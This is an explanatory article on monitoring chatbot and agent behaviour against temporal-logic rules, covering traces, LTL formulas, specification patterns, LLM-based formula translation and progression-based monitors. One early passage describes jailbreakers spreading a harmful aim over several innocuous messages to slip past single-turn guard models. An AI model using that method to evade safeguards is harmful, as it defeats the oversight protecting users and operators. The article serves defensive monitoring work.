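# Runtime monitoring of language model outputs against temporal-logic specifications

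## Conversations as traces and rules as formulas

Runtime monitoring means checking a system against a written rule while the system runs. Programmers have monitored ordinary software this way since about 2000. More recently, researchers have extended the method to chatbots, large language models and agents, which are language models that act through tools such as a search engine or a payment system. The rule is a formula in temporal logic, a family of logics with operators such as "next", "always" and "until". A small program reads the conversation, or the agent's actions, one step at a time and reports whether the behaviour so far complies.

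The method suits rules about the order of events. Suppose a shop forbids its assistant to ship a product before payment is confirmed, and the assistant writes "Your parcel is on its way". Whether this message breaks the rule depends on whether payment was confirmed earlier in the conversation, which the wording of the message doesn't show. A filter that checks messages one at a time therefore cannot enforce the rule, however accurately it classifies each message.

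In *SpecGuard*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) study jailbreaks, attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules. They observe that guard models, the classifiers that screen a chatbot's traffic, mostly judge a single prompt or reply. Some accept the full history as input, but they still return a risk score or label that doesn't refer to the order of the turns. Attackers exploit this by spreading a harmful aim over several messages, each innocuous when read alone. Newer defences do reason across turns, but Li and colleagues argue that their definition of a violation is contained in trained weights or a prompt, where nobody can inspect it or check it separately.

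The same difficulty arises with agents' actions. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example that authentication must precede access to data, and *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that current guardrails fail to prevent violations of such ordering rules. Cedar, an access-rule language that Amazon Web Services (AWS) uses to control agents' tool calls, shows why. According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026), a Cedar policy gives the same answer to the same request regardless of what happened before. This makes policies easy to analyse but unable to enforce rules about sequences of actions.

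### From text to trace

Before anyone can state a rule about order, there has to be an exact notion of the thing that has an order. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, start from a black box M. At each step t the box receives an input i_t and returns an output o_t, which may depend on the whole history up to that point:

o_t = M(i_1, o_1, …, i_{t−1}, o_{t−1}, i_t)

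The definition does not include weights, source code or architecture, so it suits a company that builds a product on somebody else's model and sees only the inputs and outputs. Such a company may still be held responsible for the result, as Air Canada was in 2024 for false statements by its chatbot. Inputs may be empty, so when a model writes ten sentences after one prompt, each sentence can count as an output, with an empty input for every sentence after the first. The designer therefore decides what counts as a step, such as a turn, a sentence or a tool call. Li and colleagues treat a user's message and the reply to it as one step.

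Formulas cannot refer to raw text, so the designer next fixes a finite set P of propositions. A proposition is a named statement that is true or false at each step, such as *pay* for "payment confirmed". A labelling function L reads the inputs and outputs so far and returns the propositions that are true at the current step. In the notation of Alamdari and colleagues,

L : (I × O)⁺ → 2^P

where I and O are the sets of possible inputs and outputs, the plus sign marks non-empty sequences of input-output pairs, and 2^P is the collection of all subsets of P. The function takes the whole history because one output often reveals too little. "Yes, go ahead" authorises a purchase only if the turn before it proposed one. In practice a labelling function can be a few lines of code, a trained classifier or another language model.

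Applying the labelling function at every step turns a dialogue into a trace, a sequence of sets of true propositions. Some formalisms allow only one event per step. Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues note in *Introduction to Runtime Verification* that this implicitly assumes that seeing one event rules out seeing any other at the same moment. A customer can pay and ask for a human in a single message, so sets are the safer choice for conversation.

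The specification is the behavioural rule, written as a formula over the propositions. The monitor reads the trace step by step and reports a verdict after each step: satisfied, violated or not yet decided. The whole arrangement looks like this:

inputs and outputs → labelling function → trace → monitor, loaded with the specification → verdict

Only the labelling function has to interpret language. Everything after it is mechanical, so two people who run the same monitor on the same trace will get the same verdict. Labelling was hardly a problem in older uses of monitoring, because the monitor could read the value of a program variable directly. Alamdari and colleagues say the main difference with language models is that their outputs are free text and may give only a partial view of the relevant propositions.

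### Linear temporal logic

The usual language for specifications is linear temporal logic, or LTL. It extends ordinary propositional logic with operators that refer to later steps of one trace. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2007), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, build its formulas from this grammar:

φ ::= true | p | ¬φ | φ ∨ φ | X φ | φ U φ

Here p is any proposition, ¬ means "not" and ∨ means "or". "And" (∧) and "implies" (→) follow from these in the usual way. A formula is true or false at a position in a trace, and w, i ⊨ φ is shorthand for "φ is true of trace w at position i". A proposition is true at position i if it belongs to the set at that position. The two basic temporal operators, next (X) and until (U), have the following definitions:

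- w, i ⊨ X φ exactly when w, i+1 ⊨ φ.
- w, i ⊨ φ U ψ exactly when there is a position k ≥ i with w, k ⊨ ψ, and w, l ⊨ φ for every position l with i ≤ l < k.

The remaining operators are abbreviations.

| Operator | Symbol | Defined as | True at a step when |
|---|---|---|---|
| next | X φ | basic | φ is true at the following step |
| until | φ U ψ | basic | ψ is true now or later, and φ is true at every step before that |
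| eventually | F φ | true U φ | φ is true now or at some later step |
| always | G φ | ¬F¬φ | φ is true now and at every later step |
| weak until | φ W ψ | (φ U ψ) ∨ G φ | φ U ψ is true, or φ stays true for ever |

Many authors draw a circle, a diamond and a square in place of X, F and G.

The until formula (¬ship) U pay requires that nothing ships before payment and that payment eventually happens. If a visitor to a shop leaves without buying, the formula is false, even though the shop's assistant did nothing wrong. Weak until drops the second requirement, so the formula also holds if payment never happens, as long as nothing ever ships.

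The "next" operator also has a weakness, because the truth of a carelessly written formula depends on how finely the designer divides the record into steps. Bartocci and colleagues consider the rule that a green traffic light should be followed by a red one. A careless formula with "next" fails if the light stays green for two steps before it turns red, or if somebody presses the pedestrian button in between, although the lights are working correctly in both cases. In a conversation, a stray "thanks" is enough to make such a formula fail.

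The definitions above assume an infinite trace. A monitor observes only a finite prefix of that trace, so its verdicts must include "not yet decided".

### A shop assistant with two rules

For example, an online shop might have an assistant that answers questions, takes orders and can pass a customer to a member of staff. The shop has two rules, which can be expressed with four propositions: *ask_human* (the customer asks for a human), *handover* (the assistant passes the customer to one), *pay* (payment is confirmed) and *ship* (the assistant orders the shipment).

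- **Rule A.** No shipping before payment is confirmed: (¬ship) W pay.
- **Rule B.** Whenever the customer asks for a human, a handover eventually follows: G(ask_human → F handover), or in words, always(ask_human → eventually handover).

With one turn as one step, a short dialogue gives the following trace.

| Step | What happens | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The customer wants to ask a person about the warranty, and the assistant offers to find a colleague. | {ask_human} |
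| 2 | The customer supplies the model number, and the assistant notes it. | {} |
| 3 | The assistant connects a colleague, who settles the question. | {handover} |
| 4 | The customer decides to buy, and the payment system confirms the charge. | {pay} |
| 5 | The assistant orders the shipment and gives a delivery date. | {ship} |

Rule A is satisfied at step 4, because no shipment occurred in steps 1 to 3 and payment came at step 4. After that, the formula does not restrict shipping. If the last two steps are swapped, so that the trace ends with {ship}, {pay}, Rule A is violated at step 4, and the payment at step 5 cannot repair it. Both traces contain the same five label sets, so a filter that examined each step alone could not distinguish the two dialogues.

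If the customer pays and the assistant ships within one turn, the trace records both events in the single set {pay, ship}. By the definition of until, the formula restricts shipping only at steps strictly before the payment, so the trace satisfies Rule A even if the assistant triggered the shipment just before the charge went through. A designer who cares about that order has to make each tool call a separate step.

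Rule B, by contrast, is still "not yet decided" at the end of the table. The handover at step 3 fulfills the request at step 1, but the customer might ask for a human again at step 6 and never get one. Even if the assistant had never made the handover, no step in the table would violate the rule, because a handover could always come later. Neither rule uses "next", and inserting an idle turn anywhere in the dialogue does not change the verdict on either.

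### Monitoring, model checking and auditing

A monitor checks a single conversation against a formula. Model checking, an older technique, checks whether the formula holds for every execution that a model of the system allows. ("Model" here means a mathematical description of the system, such as a diagram of states and transitions.) Bauer and colleagues describe the difference in terms of sets of traces. Model checking tests whether all possible executions belong to the set that the formula permits, whereas monitoring tests whether one given execution does. Monitoring takes far less computation for most logics. Model checking also runs into state explosion, in which the number of states to explore often grows beyond what a computer can handle.

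For language models the larger obstacle is that model checking needs a precise description of the system in advance, and nobody has one. Ferrando (2025), in *Watchdogs and Oracles*, calls verifying such models before deployment impractical, because their internal reasoning is opaque and their developers keep updating them. Their observable behaviour can still be supervised. Model checking is useful where someone can describe something simpler than the language model itself. Gatti, Mascardi and Ferrando (2024), in *RV4Chatbot*, cite a project that used the model checker UPPAAL to check the planned conversation flow of a hotel-booking chatbot at the design stage. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which also concerns verification before execution, describes work from 2025 that translates plans written by a language model into a state diagram and LTL, then runs the model checker NuSMV on them. These checks cover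 only the flow chart or the plan. If the live system departs from it, the result no longer applies, but a monitor may still catch the departure.

A monitor checks only the conversations it is run on, so a thousand compliant conversations do not prove that the next one will comply. Testing has the same limitation, and Bauer and colleagues compare a monitor to a test oracle, the component that decides whether a program under test behaved correctly. They note that testers usually write an oracle by hand, while software generates a monitor from the formula.

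Auditing applies the same check to stored logs. Alamdari and colleagues define a log auditor as a program that takes a finished record and returns a verdict for its first step, its first two steps, and so on up to the whole record. Running a monitor on each of these portions in turn therefore produces an auditor. Li and colleagues use the same monitors for live operation and audits. In live operation, their system holds each reply in a private buffer and releases it only if the monitors find no forbidden pattern in the dialogue including that reply. In an audit, it replays an old dialogue in order and records where the first match occurred. The logic is identical, but an audit finds a violation of Rule A only after the parcel has shipped.

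### Origins

The logic is much older than its use in monitoring language models. In *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (1977), Pnueli wanted a way to prove things about programs that are not supposed to stop, such as operating systems. The correctness proofs of the time dealt with programs that take an input, compute and return a result, so they were of little use for this. An operating system should, for example, eventually grant every request. Pnueli expressed such requirements with two operators, F and G, adapted from philosophers' tense logic. His formula for "whenever p is true, q will follow" is G(p → Fq), and Rule B is an instance of it with a customer in place of a user program.

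Pnueli aimed to prove properties of programs, and using such formulas to monitor programs as they run caught on only around the turn of the century. Bartocci and colleagues trace the research community's name, "runtime verification", to a workshop founded in 2001. *An Overview of the Runtime Verification Tool Java PathExplorer* (Havelund and Rosu, 2002) describes an early tool that checked a running Java program against temporal-logic properties supplied by the user. The tool also helped to automate the changes to the program's compiled code that monitoring requires.

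When Gatti and colleagues published their chatbot monitor in 2024, they knew of no earlier work, apart from their own, on runtime verification of conversations between humans and chatbots. Their bots were the older, intent-based kind, in which a classifier matches each message to one of a fixed list of intents and a developer designs the answers in advance. This made labelling comparatively easy, because the recognised intent could serve as the event. Their test case was a bot for laying out a factory floor, with rules such as never placing a robot where another object already stands.

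Work on language models followed within about a year. *An Approach to Checking Correctness for Agentic Systems* (2025) describes a three-agent system in which the researchers replaced two of the agents' models with smaller ones. The agents then began to call tools in the wrong order and make mistakes in handoffs to each other, and the temporal formulas flagged both faults. For dialogue, *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes TemporalGuard, which treats a conversation with a language model as a trace and checks it against rules about earlier steps. TemporalGuard is a counterexample to the claim by Li and colleagues that their system of October 2026 was the first to apply runtime verification to a language model's conversational behaviour. The framework that Alamdari and colleagues presented in June also covers dialogue.

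Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies of agent safety and judged runtime monitoring the most mature way to enforce rules on agents, but found that its guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons. Commercial products have begun to support rules that cover longer histories. In August 2026 InfoQ reported that AWS had released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose rules can depend on a session's history. An example in AWS's product documentation, *Temporal policies*, permits an agent to sell shares only if a matching approval occurred within the previous hour, which is close to Rule A with a time limit added. Dogwood has no counterpart to Rule B yet, and InfoQ lists rules about what must eventually happen among the features AWS plans to add.

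## Writing a behavioural rule as a formula

Written policies mostly reuse a small number of temporal patterns. In the late 1990s, Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett catalogued these patterns in *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification* so that engineers could pick a ready-made formula. They examined over 500 specifications to build the catalogue, according to the lecture slides *SPECS Patterns*.

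Each entry in Specification Patterns' *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL* combines a pattern, such as "P never happens", with a scope, the part of the trace where the pattern has to hold. For "P never happens", the formula is G ¬P over the whole trace, F R → (¬P U R) before an event R, and G(Q → G ¬P) from an event Q onwards.

The table below applies the most common patterns to conversations. Each row gives a correct formula, an incorrect one that looks reasonable, and a trace that satisfies only one of them. All steps after the last one shown in a trace are empty.

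| Pattern | Rule | Formula | Plausible wrong formula | Trace on which they differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always | Every reply discloses that it comes from an AI. | G disclose | disclose | {disclose}, {}: breach missed |
| never | The assistant never promises a refund. | G ¬promise | ¬G promise | {promise}, {}: breach missed |
| never after | Once a customer opts out, no more advertising. | G(opt_out → G ¬advert) | G(opt_out → ¬advert) | {opt_out}, {advert}: breach missed |
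| response | Rule B: a request for a human leads to a handover. | G(ask_human → F handover) | ask_human → F handover | {}, {ask_human}: breach missed |
| precedence | Rule A: no shipping before payment. | (¬ship) W pay | G(pay → F ship) | {ship}: breach missed |
| never between | No transfers between a fraud alert and its clearance. | G((alert ∧ ¬clear) → (¬transfer W clear)) | G(alert → G ¬transfer) | {alert}, {clear}, {transfer}: false alarm |

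The wrong formula for precedence reverses the rule. It requires the shop to ship paid goods, which is sensible, but it also allows the shop to ship unpaid goods. A missed breach can go unnoticed for months, whereas a false alarm like the one in the last row is soon discovered because somebody complains.

The catalogue's entry for "never between Q and R" is G((Q ∧ ¬R ∧ F R) → (¬P U R)), which applies only if R eventually occurs. In the fraud-alert rule, Q is the alert, R is its clearance and P is a money transfer. If nobody ever clears the alert, the assistant can transfer money at the next step and still satisfy the formula. If somebody clears the alert after the transfer, the formula is false, but a monitor can establish this only at the clearance, when the money has already gone. The version in the table leaves out F clear and uses weak until, so a monitor can detect the violation at the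 transfer.

### How people misread LTL

In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) tested how well people understand LTL formulas. They started the project after a speaker at a research colloquium made a mistake while introducing LTL and nobody in the audience noticed. Their participants were students on an applied logic course and 29 researchers who had used LTL, most of them in formal methods.

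Writing a formula from an English sentence, which policy authors have to do, was the hardest task. The students got 47% of these answers wrong in both of the later survey rounds, and the researchers got 28% wrong. When translating formulas into English, the students got 23% and 24% wrong, and the researchers got 15% wrong.

The most common error in writing formulas was leaving out an "always", either at the front or inside. The wrong formulas for advertising and for Rule B in the table both contain this error. Without the outer "always", the formula for Rule B applies only to a request made at the first step.

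Students also misread "until" (U). When asked to put formulas into English, half of the 2021 students and nine of the eleven in 2022 took U for weak until. A designer who made this mistake would write Rule A as (¬ship) U pay, and the monitor would wrongly report a violation whenever a customer left without buying. Others believed that x U y requires x to become false when y becomes true, which it doesn't. *Eventually, Understanding*, a talk on teaching LTL (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026), presents this last misreading beside the correct reading as a quiz.

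A subtler mistake also caught some of the researchers. Suppose a company wants its assistant to apologise exactly once. A natural attempt is

F(apology ∧ X G ¬apology)

which seems to say that an apology comes and no other follows. But an assistant that apologises five times also satisfies it, because the fifth apology has none after it. People who write this formula assume that "eventually" picks out the first apology, whereas any apology will do. A correct version is (¬apology) U (apology ∧ X G ¬apology).

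The participants had no checking tool, and Greenman and colleagues acknowledge that practice may differ. They add that a tool would not necessarily help, since the system and the formula can be wrong in the same way. *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) extends the group's work to traces that end.

### Safety, liveness and deadlines

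Rule A is a safety property because every trace that violates it does so within a finite prefix, and nothing that follows can undo the violation. Rule B is a liveness property because every finite trace can be continued in a way that satisfies it.

Some formulas combine safety and liveness. For example, the strong until φ U ψ is equivalent to (φ W ψ) ∧ F ψ, where φ W ψ is the safety part and F ψ is the liveness part.

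A monitor can never report a violation of a pure liveness property on an unbounded trace. Such a property is also weaker than most policy authors intend. Alamdari and colleagues give the rule that a valid invoice must eventually be paid, which a company satisfies even if it pays months later. In practice, "eventually" therefore usually needs a deadline.

One option is to count steps. The following formula gives the assistant three further steps to arrange a handover:

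G(ask_human → (handover ∨ X handover ∨ XX handover ∨ XXX handover))

This is a safety property, and a violation shows three steps after the request. But the formula uses "next", so three idle turns of small talk use up the allowance. An event can serve as the deadline instead. If *close* means that the assistant ends the conversation, then

G(ask_human → (¬close W handover))

forbids it to close before the handover. Idle turns make no difference here, although the assistant could keep the customer waiting indefinitely as long as it never closes. A deadline in minutes needs a clock, which signal temporal logic (STL), a relative of LTL with time intervals on its operators, provides.

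The end of the session can also be the deadline. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) supervises agents that follow written procedures, such as a company's travel manual. The manual requires the agent to check the distance before it books anything, and forbids flights on routes under 500 km. An agent that checks the distance and then stops complies with both of these safety rules, so the specification adds F(train booked ∨ flight booked), which requires a booking before the session ends. Most sets of safety rules need a similar addition, because an assistant that does nothing rarely violates them.

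### Formulas about the past

Rule A restricts the future from the start of the conversation: no shipping until payment. A warehouse clerk would more naturally put it the other way round, and say that if we are shipping now, payment must have come earlier. Past-time operators express this directly. Cohen and Peled (2024), in *End-to-End AI Generated Runtime Verification from Natural Language Specification*, define the basic ones, "previous" (⊖) and "since" (S), as mirror images of "next" and "until":

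- w, i ⊨ ⊖ φ exactly when there is a preceding step and w, i−1 ⊨ φ.
- w, i ⊨ φ S ψ exactly when there is a position j ≤ i with w, j ⊨ ψ, and w, k ⊨ φ for every position k with j < k ≤ i.

"Once" (O φ, meaning that φ is true now or was true earlier) abbreviates true S φ, and "historically" (H φ) abbreviates ¬O¬φ. Rule A then has two equivalent forms:

- future: (¬ship) W pay
- past: G(ship → O pay)

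The past form is easy to check, since the monitor only has to evaluate ship → O pay at each step. It stores one bit for O pay, which starts as false and becomes true at the first payment:

new value of O pay = pay ∨ old value of O pay

If the assistant ships at step 4 and the customer pays at step 5, the bit is still false at step 4, so the monitor reports a violation there. The monitor updates "since" in a similar way. The formula φ S ψ is true now if ψ is true now, or if φ is true now and φ S ψ was true at the previous step.

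Past operators also make the rule easy to tighten. Both forms of Rule A allow payment and shipment in the same step. Writing ship → ⊖ O pay requires payment at a strictly earlier step. The future equivalent, (¬ship) W (pay ∧ ¬ship), takes longer to work out and is easier to get wrong.

Formulas that look only backwards, checked at every step in this way, express safety properties, so they cannot replace Rule B. They can still track whether a request is outstanding:

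(¬handover) S (ask_human ∧ ¬handover)

This formula is true at a step if a customer has asked for a human and no handover has happened since. If it is true when the session closes, the assistant has left a request unanswered.

### What propositional LTL cannot express

A monitor for an LTL formula needs only finite memory, which limits the rules about quantities that LTL can express. LTL can in principle express "At most two refusals in any ten consecutive steps", because a designer can list the 120 ways three refusals can fall within ten steps and forbid them all. It cannot express "Refusals never exceed 5% of replies so far", because that rule compares two counts that can both grow without limit. Alamdari and colleagues define a property more generally, so that its value can be a statistic about how often events occur. Within LTL, the usual workaround is to have ordinary code do the counting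 and supply the result as a proposition, such as *refusals_over_limit*.

Identity is a harder problem. A bank may require that a customer authenticates before the assistant refunds money to that customer. The formula G(refund → O auth) doesn't capture this. If Ana authenticates at step 1 and the assistant refunds Ben at step 2, the trace is {auth}, {refund}, which satisfies the formula. With a short, fixed list of customers, the designer could write one copy of the rule for each name. For customers not known in advance, the rule needs a variable:

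for every customer c, G(refund(c) → O auth(c))

In the travel rules of Anand and colleagues, propositions carry the origin and destination of a trip, so a distance check for Toronto to Chicago does not permit a booking from Toronto to Montreal. A separate constraint solver handles limits on other arguments, such as the conditions for booking business class, because propositional formulas cannot express numeric ranges or choose among unlimited possible values. Other researchers build data into the logic itself. In *Another Look at LTL Modulo Theory over Finite and Infinite Traces*, Bombardelli, Cimatti and colleagues study versions of LTL with first-order statements in place of simple propositions, and AgentLTL and Agent-C apply first-order languages to agents' tool calls.

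LTL can express more than people sometimes think. In the first round of the misconceptions study, four answers said that an English sentence could not be expressed in LTL, and all four were wrong. But LTL does not define what its propositions mean. A formula can require a warm greeting before anything else, but the labelling function determines what counts as warm.

### Translating policy text with language models

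Because people find formulas hard to write, researchers have tried using language models to write them. If a model's output breaks the grammar of LTL, a parser rejects it at once. A valid formula that expresses a different rule from the one intended is a greater danger, because a parser accepts it, as it would every wrong formula in the table of patterns.

*nl2spec* (Cosler, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) presented an early system that let users repair translations piece by piece. The model splits a sentence into fragments and gives a subformula for each. The user corrects any faulty fragment, and the model tries again. For "whenever a holds, b holds as well", the tool first produced G(a ∧ b), which requires both at every step, and changing one fragment to "→ b" fixed it. Five experts supplied 36 sentences that they expected to be difficult. OpenAI's Codex model translated 16 correctly at first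 and 31 after corrections. Cosler and colleagues made the corrections themselves, so the higher figure applies to users who can recognise the right formula.

At least nine of the 36 sentences are ambiguous. In one, whenever a holds, b must hold "in the next two steps". The expert meant now or at the next step, G(a → (b ∨ X b)), but the tool's formula, G(a → XX b), requires b exactly two steps later. Another reader might expect b at both of the following steps. The test counted only the expert's reading as correct.

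In *LTLGUARD*, Andresel, Mateis and colleagues (2026) wanted small open-weight models to translate sentences into formulas, so that companies could keep confidential requirements on their own computers. Their system retrieves similar solved examples for the model to imitate, blocks output that breaks the grammar and returns parser errors to the model. They tested it on 70 of their own sentence-formula pairs and on the 36 hard sentences from nl2spec.

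| Test set | System | Valid syntax | Correct meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 pairs | Qwen2.5-14B alone | 95.7% | 68.5% |
| 70 pairs | Qwen2.5-14B, best LTLGUARD version | 97.1% | 78.6% |
| 70 pairs | Mistral-7B, full LTLGUARD | 92.8% | 38.5% |
| 36 hard sentences | nl2spec with Codex, first attempt | not reported | 44.4% |
| 36 hard sentences | nl2spec with Codex, after corrections | not reported | 86.1% |
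| 36 hard sentences | LTLGUARD, with overlapping examples | 100% | 75.0% |
| 36 hard sentences | LTLGUARD, without them | 97.2% | 50.0% |

The gap between syntax and meaning is clearest in Mistral-7B's results, where nearly all the formulas were valid but most were wrong. When Andresel and colleagues added only the grammar to Qwen's prompt and enforced it during generation, valid output rose from 95.7% to 97.1%, but correct output fell from 68.5% to 50.0%.

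Accuracy on the 36 hard sentences fell from 75% to 50% in the second run because Andresel and colleagues removed the retrieval examples that had the same structure as a test sentence. Fifteen of the 36 sentences had such an example in the first run. The 50% figure is the better guide to unfamiliar rules, though it rises to 63.9% if plausible alternative readings count as correct. A company whose policies resemble one another may be able to reach 75%, because it can store its own approved translations as examples.

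Larger models still make many translation errors. *SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, twenty examples and tested it on LTL items at three levels of complexity. The model got 64.9% of the simplest items wrong and 50.3% at each of the other levels. Nearly all its errors on the simplest items were in the choice of operator or in how much of the sentence an operator covered. An older, much smaller model that other researchers had fine-tuned on this benchmark was wrong only about 2% of the time. The gap suggests that much of the task is learning the benchmark's conventions. The benchmark also pairs 114 instructions with conflicting reference formulas, so no translator could get all of those right.

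Wang and colleagues therefore let the system decline to answer. GPT-5.2 translates each formula back into English, and a different model, GPT-5.4, compares the result with the original instruction. The system also translates the instruction five times and measures how far the formulas agree. It averages the two measures into a suspicion score and accepts a formula only if the score is at or below a threshold τ. To set τ, it takes n instructions with known answers and chooses the largest value for which

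(n/(n+1)) · R(τ) + 1/(n+1) ≤ α

where R(τ) is the share of all n translations that are both accepted and wrong, and α is the error rate the user will tolerate. If new instructions resemble those n, wrong formulas get through at an expected rate of at most α. The price can be steep. With all three levels of LTL pooled and α at 10%, the system declined every instruction. Agreement between repeated attempts is weak evidence by itself, since 37.5% of the consistent translations in the STL tests were still wrong.

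A policy's author can also check a formula against example traces without reading LTL. Cohen and Peled asked GPT-4 to translate 30 of the nl2spec sentences, reworded in the past tense, and it got 28 right. They also asked it to write short traces that comply with or violate each sentence. For the two sentences it mistranslated, five of the six traces meant to comply were correct, so running the wrong formulas on those traces could have exposed the errors.

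Anand and colleagues automate this comparison. One model translates the manual while another writes test traces and labels them as compliant or not, and a program reports every disagreement between formula and label. The translating model can then revise the formula or challenge the label. If the formula and labels end up agreeing, that is evidence but not proof that the formula fits the manual, because both models may have misread the same sentence. Andresel and colleagues describe LLMon, a 2025 tool that generates several candidate formulas, shows the user traces on which they differ, and leaves the decision to the user. A shop manager who doesn't know temporal logic can still say whether an order that shipped before payment broke the rule.

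## Computing a verdict before the conversation ends

Once the designer has settled on a formula, the monitor has to apply it to a conversation that is still going on. By the definitions of LTL, a formula is true or false of an infinite trace, but at step 3 of a dialogue the monitor has only three sets of labels. Bauer and colleagues bridge this gap by considering every way the trace could continue. If u is the finite trace so far and uσ is u followed by an infinite continuation σ, the verdict on a formula φ is

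- **satisfied** if uσ ⊨ φ for every σ,
- **violated** if uσ ⊨ φ for no σ,
- **not yet decided** otherwise.

This is the three-valued semantics of LTL, or LTL₃. A verdict of satisfied or violated is final because it holds for every possible continuation of the conversation. The monitor reports it at the earliest step at which the outcome is certain.

That step can come before any single rule has been broken. Suppose the shop adds two rules. The assistant must email a receipt at some point, F receipt, and it must not email one after the customer opts out, G(opt_out → G ¬receipt). If the customer opts out before the receipt is sent, the assistant will have to break one of the rules. The conjunction of the two formulas is therefore violated at the opt-out, although each formula alone is still undecided.

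### Rules that never get a verdict

Rule B, G(ask_human → F handover), stays undecided forever, because later steps can always fulfil or break it. Bauer and colleagues call a finite trace "ugly" for a formula if no further steps can lead to a conclusive verdict, and they call a formula monitorable if it has no ugly traces. For Rule B every trace is ugly, including the empty one, so running a three-valued monitor on it is useless.

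Some liveness properties do not have this defect. A monitor for F handover can never report a violation, but it can report satisfaction at the first handover. All safety and co-safety properties are monitorable. A co-safety property is one whose satisfaction can always be confirmed after finitely many steps.

Many formulas are not monitorable, including 44% of those in Bauer and colleagues' experiments, according to *From LTL to rLTL Monitoring* (Mascle, Neider and colleagues, 2018). The paper proposes a logic with five truth values instead of two. For "always p", the values distinguish whether p holds at every step, at every step from some point on, infinitely often, only finitely often, or never. A drone's wobble during take-off then counts as a mild violation of "always stable", and the monitor can still report partial success later. All the formulas from the earlier experiments are monitorable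 in this logic. For Rule B, though, the logic adds very little. A monitor could additionally establish only that ask_human → F handover was true at one or more steps, which is certain as soon as the dialogue contains a step without a request.

### When the dialogue closes

LTLf evaluates formulas over sequences that end, as conversations do. F φ requires φ at some step before the end, G φ requires it at every step up to the end, and X φ is false at the last step because there is no next one. When the customer closes the chat, Rule B is true if a handover followed every request and false if a request is still outstanding.

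A monitor can also report whether the dialogue would satisfy the specification if it ended now. *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)* (Winkler, Klassen and colleagues, 2026) uses four verdicts: permanently satisfied, currently satisfied, currently violated and permanently violated. "Currently" means that the verdict would stand if the trace stopped here but that some continuation would reverse it. Rule B is currently violated while a customer waits for a human and currently satisfied the rest of the time, which a supervisor would want to see on a dashboard. Every LTLf formula is monitorable in the sense that one of these four verdicts can be computed at any point in the trace.

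The end of the conversation also affects the choice between until and weak until. While the conversation continues, (¬ship) U pay and (¬ship) W pay always get the same three-valued verdict, because a payment could still come. Their verdicts under LTLf differ only when a visitor leaves without buying.

Some formulas mean different things on finite and infinite traces. G F summary requires the assistant to keep producing summaries forever on an infinite trace, but on a finite trace it is true exactly when the last step contains a summary. *LTLf and LDLf Monitoring* (2014) points out that runtime verification typically assumes an infinite continuation even when it checks finite traces, so a designer should find out which reading a tool uses. The designer also has to decide what counts as the end of a conversation. If customers often return to the same chat the next morning, ending it at a session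 timeout will produce violations of Rule B that somebody later corrects.

### Progression

A monitor can't try every continuation. One practical method is progression, which rewrites the formula after each step into one that the rest of the trace must satisfy. The rules below follow Bauer and Falcone's *Decentralised LTL Monitoring* (2011), with the rule for weak until derived from that operator's definition. S is the set of propositions true at the current step.

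| Formula | Its progression through S |
|---|---|
| true, false | unchanged |
| p | true if p is in S, otherwise false |
| ¬φ | ¬prg(φ, S) |
| φ ∧ ψ | prg(φ, S) ∧ prg(ψ, S) |
| φ ∨ ψ | prg(φ, S) ∨ prg(ψ, S) |
| X φ | φ |
| F φ | prg(φ, S) ∨ F φ |
| G φ | prg(φ, S) ∧ G φ |
| φ U ψ | prg(ψ, S) ∨ (prg(φ, S) ∧ φ U ψ) |
| φ W ψ | prg(ψ, S) ∨ (prg(φ, S) ∧ φ W ψ) |

Under the rule for F, for example, φ must be true now or later. If φ is true now, the whole formula becomes true. If not, the monitor carries F φ over to the next step.

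The method works because of a theorem that Alamdari and colleagues credit to Bacchus and Kabanza (2000), in *Using temporal logics to express search control knowledge for planning*. If w_i is the set of propositions true at position i of a trace w, then

w, i ⊨ φ exactly when w, i+1 ⊨ prg(φ, w_i).

The monitor can therefore discard the steps it has processed and keep only the residual formula.

Take the five-step dialogue from the shop again, and write A for Rule A, (¬ship) W pay, and B for Rule B. At step 1 the labels are {ask_human}. There is no payment and no shipment, so Rule A becomes

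false ∨ (true ∧ A) = A.

The implication inside Rule B is short for ¬ask_human ∨ F handover. Since the customer has asked and no handover has happened, Rule B becomes

(false ∨ false ∨ F handover) ∧ B = F handover ∧ B.

The residual formula now contains the outstanding request as a separate item. The full run is as follows.

| Step | Labels | Residual of Rule A | Residual of Rule B | Rule B if the dialogue closes here |
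|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {ask_human} | A | F handover ∧ B | violated |
| 2 | {} | A | F handover ∧ B | violated |
| 3 | {handover} | A | B | satisfied |
| 4 | {pay} | true | B | satisfied |
| 5 | {ship} | true | B | satisfied |

Rule A becomes true at the payment and stays true. If we swap the last two steps, the rule becomes false ∨ (false ∧ A) at step 4, which simplifies to false, and it stays false.

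To get the last column, Winkler and colleagues progress the formula through each step twice, once normally and once with an extra proposition *last* that marks the end of the trace. With *last* in the set, nothing can be carried over to a later step, so F handover becomes true if a handover happens at this step and false otherwise.

### The TRAC algorithm

Alamdari and colleagues built their monitor for language models on progression. They call it TRAC, for Temporal Rule Assessment and Compliance. It starts with the specification as the residual formula and an empty witness, and at each step it does the following:

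1. Pass the input to the language model and collect the output.
2. Run the labelling function on the whole history to get the set S of propositions true now.
3. Progress the residual formula through S.
4. If the formula has changed, add the step number, input, output, labels and new residual formula to the witness.
5. Report the witness and a verdict: violated if the formula is false, satisfied if it is true, and not yet decided in all other cases.

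Several rules can run side by side, each with its own residual formula, or the designer can join them into one conjunction.

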